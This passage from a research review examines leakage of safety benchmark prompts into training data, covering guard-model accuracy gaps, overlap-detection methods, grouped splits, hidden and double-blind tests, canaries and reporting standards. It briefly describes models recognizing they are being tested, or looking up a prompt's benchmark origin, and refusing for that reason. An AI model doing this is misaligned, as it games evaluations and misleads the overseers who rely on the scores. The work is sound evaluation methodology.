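| Llama Guard 3 1B | 60.9% | 51.0% | 59% | 50% |
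| ShieldGemma 9B | 57.5% | 29.7% | 34% | 25% |
| Granite Guardian 3.2 5B | 56.2% | 49.7% | 50% | 49% |
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 51.1% | 24.8% | 22% | 19% |

(Young's table leaves out the tenth model, a community version of Llama Guard.)

The correction removes most of the gap for some models. For Llama Guard 3 8B, the gap falls from 26 points to about 3, well within the margin of error. For the three most accurate models, it is still between 39 and 61 points, far too large to be due to chance.

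Young recommends considering models with small gaps, such as Granite Guardian 3.2 5B, but a model with a small gap can still have other problems. Granite Guardian correctly flagged only half of the harmful prompts in either pool. It explicitly allowed just 12.5% of them, so most of its misses must have been responses that the scoring program couldn't read as a verdict. Its accuracy therefore partly measures how well it followed the output format.

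### Leaked prompts or harder ones?

Young suggests that the best models may have trained on the public prompts, but acknowledges that the study can't prove it. The new prompts may simply have been harder. Young wrote them in a different style from the direct requests in JailbreakBench and chose kinds of prompt that seemed likely to get past the models.

Among the public prompts, error rates depended heavily on difficulty. Averaged over all ten models, they ranged from 9% to 28% on JailbreakBench's categories but were about 55% on two public collections of jailbreak prompts. One of those collections dates from 2022 and 2023, so the models' developers had plenty of time to train on it. Being public doesn't make a prompt easy to flag, although the developers may not have used these collections.

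An evaluator could separate the explanations by writing new prompts that match the public ones in topic, style, length and difficulty, and by rewriting the public prompts in the style of Young's new ones. If leakage is the cause, models should do worse on the matched new prompts than on the public originals. If style is the cause, they should do about equally well on the originals and the matched prompts, and badly on the rewritten prompts. Prompts from a hidden test set could serve as the matched prompts if they were similar enough to the public ones.

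In *Your Safety Benchmark Is Lying to You*, Wedd compared models to try to separate the effect of leakage from that of harder prompts. Qwen3-8B, a chat model, helped with 9 of 59 AdvBench prompts and 59 of 60 new ones, a gap of 83 percentage points. The gap for an Nvidia model was 33 points. Wedd attributes 33 points of Qwen's gap to the new prompts being harder and the other 50 to leakage. This works only if the new prompts are harder by the same amount for both models, which nobody has checked.

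The scoring in Wedd's study is also unreliable. Wedd used a keyword search to identify refusals, and its agreement with a language-model judge was barely better than chance (kappa of about 0.1). Wedd argues that the errors cancel out because the same program scored both sets. They would cancel only if the program made the same errors on both, which is doubtful because the new prompts were about robots and were longer and more detailed. Wedd notes that the study lacks a control set of new prompts in AdvBench's own direct format.

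*When Benchmarks Lie* (2026) has a better design for measuring the effect of a shared source. The researchers trained simple classifiers to recognize malicious prompts from the internal state of Llama 3.1 8B. When the test prompts came from the same datasets as the training prompts, one classifier ranked a malicious prompt above a harmless one 99.7% of the time. When the researchers left each dataset out of training in turn and tested on it, the figure fell to 91.2%, which made ranking errors about 30 times as common.

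This comparison changes the training data but keeps the source of the test prompts fixed, so harder test prompts are a much less likely explanation for the drop. Removing a whole dataset also makes the training data less varied, which could account for part of the drop. The result is for classifiers, and a chat model that has learned to refuse may respond differently.

A perfect score on a test that may have leaked is weak evidence of memorization, because an easy test can also produce one. *GuardNet* (2026) reports a perfect score for protectai-v2, a small classifier, on a test that overlaps with public data, and interprets it as memorization. The classifier did worse than *GuardNet*'s own model on 200 JailbreakBench examples that were new to both, but the two tests may differ in difficulty.

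### Can training on a safety prompt make a model fail it?

A leak might also make a model look less safe. Aithos' *Why Safety Prompts Should Stay Out of Training Data* claims that this happens when models train on published safety prompts. The study used one prompt, published in November 2023, that tests whether a model will carry out illegal insider trading. It compared this prompt with 200 rewordings of various lengths, running each 100 times per model. Llama 3.3 failed on the original more than 85% of the time and Qwen 3 about 31%, but both almost always refused much shorter versions.

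The design doesn't support the claim, because Aithos didn't train any model on the prompt or show that the prompt was in any model's training data. Claude Haiku 3, which Aithos says shouldn't have had access to the prompt, also failed more often on the original and on rewordings of similar length. Claude Sonnet 4 refused every version. Selection is a simpler explanation. The original researchers reported that GPT-4 often failed on this prompt, and a prompt known for causing failures will probably cause more of them than a typical rewording.

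Training on leaked prompts could still make a model refuse less often. Papers on jailbreaks sometimes print a harmful request together with a model's harmful answer, and training on such text gives a model an example of complying. As with CASE-Bench's safe contexts, the response paired with the prompt should determine whether the score rises or falls. Testing this would require training one copy of a model on the prompts paired with refusals and another on the same prompts paired with harmful answers, then comparing both with a copy trained on neither.

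### The missing experiment

Nobody appears to have deliberately trained a chat model on part of a refusal benchmark to compare its fulfillment rates on the leaked and unseen prompts. The closest comparison is the gap between PsychoSafe's scores on SORRY-Bench and XSTest, but PsychoSafe's overlap with SORRY-Bench wasn't planned as an experiment.

A basic version of this experiment would take little compute. Researchers could fine-tune a small model on refusals to a random 220 of SORRY-Bench's 440 prompts and test it on all 440. If the model helped with 2% of the leaked half and 12% of the unseen half, the margin of error on the ten-point difference would be about five points, so SORRY-Bench alone is large enough to detect a gap of that size. Detecting a gap of two or three points would require more prompts, or several random splits and training seeds.

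Researchers would also need a comparison model, as in the experiments proposed for CASE-Bench and PsychoSafe. They would train this one on refusals to an equal number of harmful prompts from an unrelated source. If the model trained on SORRY-Bench improved more than the comparison model on the unseen half, the difference would measure the effect of training on prompts from the same source as the test.

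## Controlling leakage in a refusal evaluation

No single check rules out leakage, so a careful evaluation needs several. The evaluator first traces where the training and test prompts came from, then compares their texts and splits the data so that related prompts stay on the same side. Testing on hidden or newly written prompts can reveal some of the leakage these steps miss.

### Tracing the sources

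A dataset's name often gives no hint of where its prompts came from. The table traces the main datasets discussed so far.

| Dataset | Immediate sources | Sources further back |
|---|---|---|
| HarmBench, standard behaviors | New prompts modeled on AdvBench and TDC 2023 | – |
| JailbreakBench | AdvBench, TDC 2023/HarmBench, new prompts | – |
| StrongREJECT | Earlier benchmarks, language models, its own developers | – |
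| SORRY-Bench | AdvBench, HarmBench, StrongREJECT, at least seven others, new prompts | TDC 2023 |
| CASE-Bench | SORRY-Bench's first version | SORRY-Bench's sources |
| CarryOnBench | CASE-Bench | SORRY-Bench and its sources |
| CAST, harmful training prompts | Machine-written variations on SORRY-Bench | SORRY-Bench's sources |
| REACT, steering data and related test | CAST's data release | SORRY-Bench and its sources |
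| PsychoSafe, training data | SORRY-Bench, HarmBench, StrongREJECT, at least 12 others | AdvBench, TDC 2023 |

A developer who trains on AdvBench and tests on CarryOnBench is using linked datasets, though their names don't show it. CarryOnBench reuses prompts from CASE-Bench, which took them from SORRY-Bench. SORRY-Bench drew on HarmBench, whose standard behaviors are modeled on AdvBench.

Tracing where prompts came from shows where to look for overlap, but not how much there is. CASE-Bench contains every base prompt from SORRY-Bench's first version, while SORRY-Bench has few exact copies of older prompts. Tracing also depends on accurate records. Machine-written prompts are especially hard to trace, because the model that wrote them may have learned from older datasets. Röttger and colleagues found that language models had generated all the prompts in 21 of the 102 safety datasets released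 since 2023.

Their review also suggests why test prompts end up in training data so often. Researchers built 112 of the 144 datasets only for evaluation and six specifically for training, so a developer looking for harmful prompts to train on will mostly find benchmarks.

### Comparing the texts

The simplest comparison looks for exact matches after normalization. A program converts both texts to lower case, strips extra spaces and punctuation, and replaces different encodings of the same character with a single one. Otherwise an added full stop could hide a copy. Exact matching rarely flags a prompt wrongly, but it misses copies with even one word changed. REACT's audit, which used this method without removing punctuation, couldn't detect reworded prompts.

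An n-gram is a sequence of n consecutive words, or of n tokens in some tools. An n-gram check lists all such sequences in a test prompt and searches for them in the training data. It can find a prompt inside a long document, or a copy with a different ending. A prompt of w words contains

w − n + 1

sequences of length n, or none if w is smaller than n. Thirteen is a common choice for n, and it works well for long passages. But a 12-word prompt contains no 13-word sequence, so a 13-gram check finds nothing even if the training data includes a perfect copy. This matters for refusal tests, because many of their prompts are one short sentence. A smaller n would find the copy, but it would also match stock phrases that appear in thousands of unrelated documents. A better solution is to compare the whole prompt whenever it is shorter than n.

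Jaccard similarity, described earlier, is the share of two prompts' distinct words that appear in both. Evaluators often treat prompts as near-duplicates if they score 0.8 or more. Consider two harmless prompts:

- Write a short guide to growing tomatoes indoors
- Write a brief guide to growing tomatoes inside

The two prompts ask for the same thing but share only 6 of 10 distinct words, so their similarity is 0.6 and a threshold of 0.8 treats them as different. An n-gram check also misses the match unless n is four or less, because the longest sequence they share is the four-word phrase "guide to growing tomatoes".

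Lowering the threshold to 0.6 would catch this pair, but it would also flag some different requests. "Write a short guide to growing mushrooms indoors" shares seven of nine distinct words with the first prompt, a similarity of 0.78. This is higher than the paraphrase's score, so any threshold that flags the paraphrase also flags this prompt. In a refusal test, the one changed word could be what makes a request harmful.

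Catching paraphrases reliably requires comparing meanings. An evaluator can collect candidates with a low word-overlap threshold, then have a language model or a person decide which ones ask for the same thing. NVIDIA's language-model check, described earlier, still missed between an eighth and a fifth of the contamination its developers had planted. A paraphrase that shares few words with the original might also never be collected as a candidate.

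It is better to remove matches from the training data before training than from the test afterwards. Deleting a leaked prompt from the test doesn't undo what the model learned from it, as the PsychoSafe case showed.

### Keeping variants together

Developers who split one collection into training and test sets have to account for variants of a prompt as well as copies. SORRY-Bench has 21 versions of each request, counting the base prompt. Suppose a program independently gives each version an 80% chance of going into the training set. The chance that none of the other 20 versions of a test prompt end up there is 0.2²⁰, or about one in 100 trillion. In practice, every test prompt would have a rewording or translation in the training data.

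A grouped split prevents this by putting each group of related prompts entirely in the training set or entirely in the test set. Mishra, Chatterjee and Maniyar (2026) used one in *Faithful Latent Harm Monitors Work No Better Than the Model's Own Behaviour*, a study of tools that detect harmful prompts. They grouped each prompt with its rewrites, any partner in a minimal pair (two prompts that differ only slightly), and near-duplicates (Jaccard similarity of at least 0.8). They then assigned each group to a set using a hash, a number computed from the group. Their code also checked that no training file shared a group with a test file.

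Rewrites are linked to their originals through records of how the dataset was made, not by comparing texts. Such a record would put the two tomato prompts in the same group, whereas their similarity of 0.6 alone would leave them in separate groups, and one could end up in training and the other in the test. Groups must also span datasets, so that a CASE-Bench item stays with the SORRY-Bench prompt it reuses.

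A grouped test is less precise than a test with the same number of independent prompts. Splitting SORRY-Bench's requests 80/20 leaves 88 requests for testing, or 1,848 prompts counting all their versions. If a model treated every version of a request alike, those prompts would give no more information than 88 independent ones. The margin of error on a 30% fulfillment rate would then be almost 10 percentage points, compared with about 2 for 1,848 independent prompts. The real margin would probably be between the two.

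Grouping also leaves the training and test sets with the same sources. Mishra and colleagues therefore built a separate test of 1,048 prompts from datasets that supplied none of the training examples. They used it only for detectors trained on a small set of prompts from AdvBench, JailbreakBench, Alpaca and XSTest, because their larger training sets shared sources with it. The separation may still be incomplete, because StrongREJECT, one of the test's sources, includes some prompts from earlier benchmarks.

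### What recent papers disclose

Papers vary widely in how they report these checks. *HARC* (Chua, Wu and colleagues, 2026) presents a fine-tuning method that ties a model's internal recognition of harm more closely to refusal. In one short appendix paragraph, the paper states that the main training set contains no prompts from the attack tests, and that another training set overlaps with the tests "in topic but not in exact prompt". It gives no matching method or counts, so readers can't judge whether the check would have caught a reworded prompt.

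It also leaves out a third set of prompts. HARC uses 300 AdvBench prompts to locate the directions in the model's internal state that represent harm and refusal, and it updates those directions every 200 training steps. Its attack tests use JailbreakBench, which took some of its behaviors from AdvBench, so some test requests could be among the 300. The effect is probably small, because each direction averages over many prompts. It could still slightly favor HARC over ordinary fine-tuning, which used the same training data but not the AdvBench prompts. (On Llama 3.1 8B, the average attack score was 9.2% for HARC and 15.7% for ordinary fine-tuning.)

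In *From Risk Classification to Action Plan Remediation*, Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained a guard model for AI agents, partly on HarmBench and JailbreakBench prompts that GPT-5.4 had rewritten as tasks involving tools. They tested it on two agent benchmarks, ASB and AgentHarm. To check for leakage, they compared six groups of test texts with the training data at seven n-gram lengths and found no overlap at 10 or 13 words.

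They conclude that their results reflect generalization rather than memorization, but the check can't establish this. Any text shorter than ten words would automatically score zero. Rewording a request also breaks up long sequences, so the check would probably miss a request that HarmBench and AgentHarm share.

REACT checked only for exact matches, but it covered both sets of training prompts, including those used only to build a steering vector. A full audit would also search for paraphrases and record each dataset's sources.

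### AILuminate's hidden test

Few developers publish their training data, so outsiders can rarely check it for test prompts. A hidden test set works without access to that data, because the evaluator keeps the prompts private and developers can't train on them.

AILuminate, a safety benchmark from the AI consortium MLCommons, has 12,000 public practice prompts and 12,000 private official test prompts for each language, covering 12 categories of hazard. Anyone can download a demo set of 1,200 practice prompts, but developers must apply to MLCommons for an official result. According to insideHPC's *MLCommons Launches LLM Safety Benchmark* (2024), none of the models in the first results had advance access to the test prompts or to the judge. The newest versions MLCommons lists are Safety v1.0, from December 2024, and a draft jailbreak test, v0.5.

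The official test grades a model by its number of violating responses, mostly in comparison with a reference system. "Good" means 0.5 to 1.5 times as many violations as the reference. "Excellent" requires a rate below 0.1%, or fewer than 12 violations in 12,000 responses, so a few mistakes by the judge could decide the grade. The grade covers only violations, so evaluators also need harmless prompts to detect a model that refuses everything.

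Hiding the prompts doesn't make them independent of the public ones. According to MLCommons' *Robust Assessment Standard*, several suppliers wrote more than twice as many prompts as the test needed, and MLCommons then divided them into the practice and official sets. A developer who trains on the practice prompts is therefore using material from the same suppliers as the hidden official set.

If the shared pool was split at random, a model that hasn't trained on either set should score about the same on both. For a violation rate of 5%, the margin of error on the difference would be only about half a percentage point, so even a small gap would suggest that the model had memorized practice prompts. But if the model had learned the style of the whole pool, both scores would improve together, leaving no gap.

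MLCommons itself warns that a good result doesn't mean a model is safe. It says that experts wrote the prompts to be clear-cut, so they aren't real user requests, and that results vary considerably with the choice of prompts and the judge's errors.

Hidden prompts can also leak during the test. When an evaluator queries a model over the internet, every prompt reaches the developer's servers, and the evaluator has to trust the developer's promise not to store it. In August 2026, Google DeepMind announced a pilot intended to reduce the need for this trust. *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026) describes running the model and the test inside a sealed computing environment, where the evaluator can't see the model's weights and Google can't see the prompts.

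OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model* describes a pilot in which the evaluation group AVERI tested Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite on unreleased MLCommons prompts, and Singapore's AI Safety Institute tested it on its own prompts. An earlier trial by Anthropic and the UK's AI Safety Institute, in 2024, used only public material. The pilot shows that the method can work with a commercial model, though the one tested was far from the most capable by then. The method protects only the prompts in the test and can't show whether the developer had already trained on similar ones.

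### New prompts, gated access and marker strings

A team without a large hidden test can write new prompts. A model's training data can't contain copies of these prompts if its training ended before they were written. This protection lasts until someone publishes the prompts or a developer saves them from a test run.

New prompts may still resemble old ones, especially if the writers imitate an existing benchmark or ask a language model for help. Röttger and colleagues found that about half of the datasets in their review were written by hand, mostly by the researchers who published them. Very few contained natural conversations between users and models. Basing some new prompts on how real users write would make the test less like the data that models train on. The new prompts also have to be as difficult as the old ones for the scores to be comparable.

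Gated access requires people to accept terms before they download a dataset. This keeps out ordinary web crawlers and can create a record of who has the data, but it can't stop someone with access from training on the prompts or sharing them. SORRY-Bench is gated, yet some of its prompts ended up in PsychoSafe's training data. Strict terms are also rare. Of the 144 datasets in Röttger and colleagues' review, 58 had the MIT license, which permits almost any use, and only two had a more restrictive custom license.

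A marker string, or canary, is a long random sequence that a dataset's developers put in each file. Model developers can search their training data for the string and discard any document that contains it. An auditor can also give a model the first half of the string and check whether the model produces the rest. A random 64-bit ending has about 18 quintillion possible values, so a correct completion is almost certainly not a guess.

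Markers work only if they stay with the prompts. Someone building a fine-tuning set usually copies just the column of prompts, without the marker. Even if AdvBench's files had contained a marker, it wouldn't have been copied into SORRY-Bench with the prompts. A model that fails to complete the marker string may therefore still have trained on the prompts. A correct completion shows only that the model saw the marker, perhaps on a web page that discussed it.

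### Which routes each control leaves open

Angulo and colleagues (August 2026) sort contamination into five routes according to the controls each one defeats. They designed the taxonomy for benchmarks in general, and the table adapts it to refusal tests.

| Route | What reaches the model | A control it defeats | What can help |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct | Test prompts, whether copied, reworded or translated | Exact matching, if someone reworded the prompts | Hiding the test, removing copies and rewordings |
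| Derivative | Older material from which the test prompts came | Hiding the test | Tracing sources |
| Temporal | News of an event that the test asks the model to predict | Tracing sources | Asking about events still in the future |
| Distributional | Other prompts of the same type and style | Writing new prompts in the old style | Varying the wording and comparing scores |
| Acquired | Test material that the model finds during the test | Every control on training data | Isolating the model, reviewing its logs |

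Keeping a test private prevents only direct leakage, where a model trains on the test prompts themselves. Temporal leakage, where the training data includes information about later events, matters for forecasting questions but rarely for refusal, because whether a request is harmful seldom depends on a later event.

A leak counts as direct only if keeping the test private would have prevented it. SORRY-Bench copied some of its prompts from older datasets that were already public, so their leak counts as derivative, even though the training data may contain them word for word. An evaluator should therefore search the training data for copies of test prompts even if the test has always been private.

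For the distributional route, Angulo and colleagues recommend that, before scoring any model, evaluators choose changes to the items that preserve what the test measures. Evaluators then report the original score, the score on the changed items, and the uncertainty in both. In a refusal test, they could turn instructions into questions or replace alarming words with neutral ones. A score difference larger than expected by chance would be evidence that the model relies on style, but not proof, because some rewordings also make harm harder to recognize.

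The acquired route applies to models that can use tools. A model with web access might look up a request, find that it comes from HarmBench, and refuse it for that reason. Whether this can happen depends on the settings of each run, so a benchmark's developers can't rule it out for everyone who uses their test.

The taxonomy excludes evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is being tested, because this recognition doesn't normally supply answers. It does in refusal tests, where the right response to every harmful prompt is to refuse. Isolation doesn't prevent evaluation awareness, but prompts that look like ordinary use might make it less likely.

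### Is training on known harmful prompts a fault?

A developer could object that a safe model should refuse HarmBench's prompts. They are public, so people with bad intentions can copy them, and it would seem odd to leave them out of safety training just to protect a test. Even a memorized refusal prevents harm, whereas memorizing the answer to a mathematics problem is of little use to anyone.

Angulo and colleagues count earlier access to a test as contamination only when it lets a model earn its score without the ability that the score is meant to show. Training on a benchmark's prompts is therefore fine if the developer claims only that the model refuses those particular prompts. Software developers do something similar when they fix a bug and keep a test to make sure it stays fixed.

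Most readers take a fulfillment rate of 2% as a prediction about harmful requests in general. If the model's training data included the test prompts, the score no longer supports that prediction.

Excluding the exact test prompts usually removes little training data. They made up only about 0.5% of PsychoSafe's training examples. Excluding everything that shares a source with SORRY-Bench would remove much more, including HarmBench and several other datasets. In that case, keeping the training data and choosing a different test makes more sense. A developer can also test a model first and train it on the benchmark prompts afterwards, as long as the published score is clearly attributed to the earlier version.

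Training on known harmful prompts is therefore defensible, and may be the right choice for a product. But it is wrong to present the resulting score as if the model had never seen the prompts.

### Open tests or hidden ones?

Hidden prompts protect a test from training, but they also prevent outsiders from checking it. With an open benchmark, anyone can repeat the evaluation, look for badly worded prompts and examine the judge's mistakes. Much of the evidence about HarmBench and SORRY-Bench comes from researchers who ran such checks. For example, they couldn't have measured the overlap between datasets if the prompts had been private.

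A hidden test also requires trust in whoever runs it. The evaluator may have business ties to the companies it tests, and outsiders can't see whether its definition of harm favors one company's policies. A developer whose model scores poorly may be unable to tell whether the model is unsafe or follows a different policy on, say, medical advice.

Double-blind testing protects the evaluator and the developer from each other, but it doesn't resolve this because it gives the public no new information. OpenMined reports that in the Google pilot the developer couldn't see the responses either, so it couldn't have pointed out a judge's errors.

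Publishing a practice set, as MLCommons does, partly solves the problem by showing outsiders what kind of prompts the test contains. An evaluator can also publish a hash of the hidden prompts before testing and release the prompts when it retires them. Anyone could then confirm that these were the original prompts and repeat the test on any models still available. The delay limits this retesting because companies often withdraw older models.

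Whether an open or a hidden test is better depends on who controls the training data. Researchers who train their own models can keep an open test out of the data and show that they did, so they gain little from hiding it. A hidden test is better for comparing commercial models, despite the loss of openness, because their training data is private and their developers benefit from good scores.

### What a paper should report

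ISED Canada's *What information should AI evaluators share?*, part of a series by an international network of evaluators, recommends giving readers enough information to understand and trust a result. Angulo and colleagues propose a form for this that accepts "unknown" as an answer, which is more useful than a blank. The form still requires judgment, because two outside coders who applied the categories to 29 documents often disagreed (the median weighted kappa was 0.21). For a refusal test, a paper should report at least:

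- the benchmark's version, the number of prompts used, and the score before and after removing any leaked ones
- the source of every prompt used in development, including those for validation, steering vectors and judges, traced back to older datasets where possible
- the texts compared for overlap, the matching method and its threshold, the number of matches, and the kinds of overlap the method would miss
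- how the split handled rewordings, translations and other variants
- results on a source-independent test and on harmless prompts, with the same judge throughout
- the judge's accuracy on a sample of the model's own responses
- the margin of error, and the variation between training seeds if the paper compares training methods
- the system prompt, the number of attempts per prompt, and whether the model had web access
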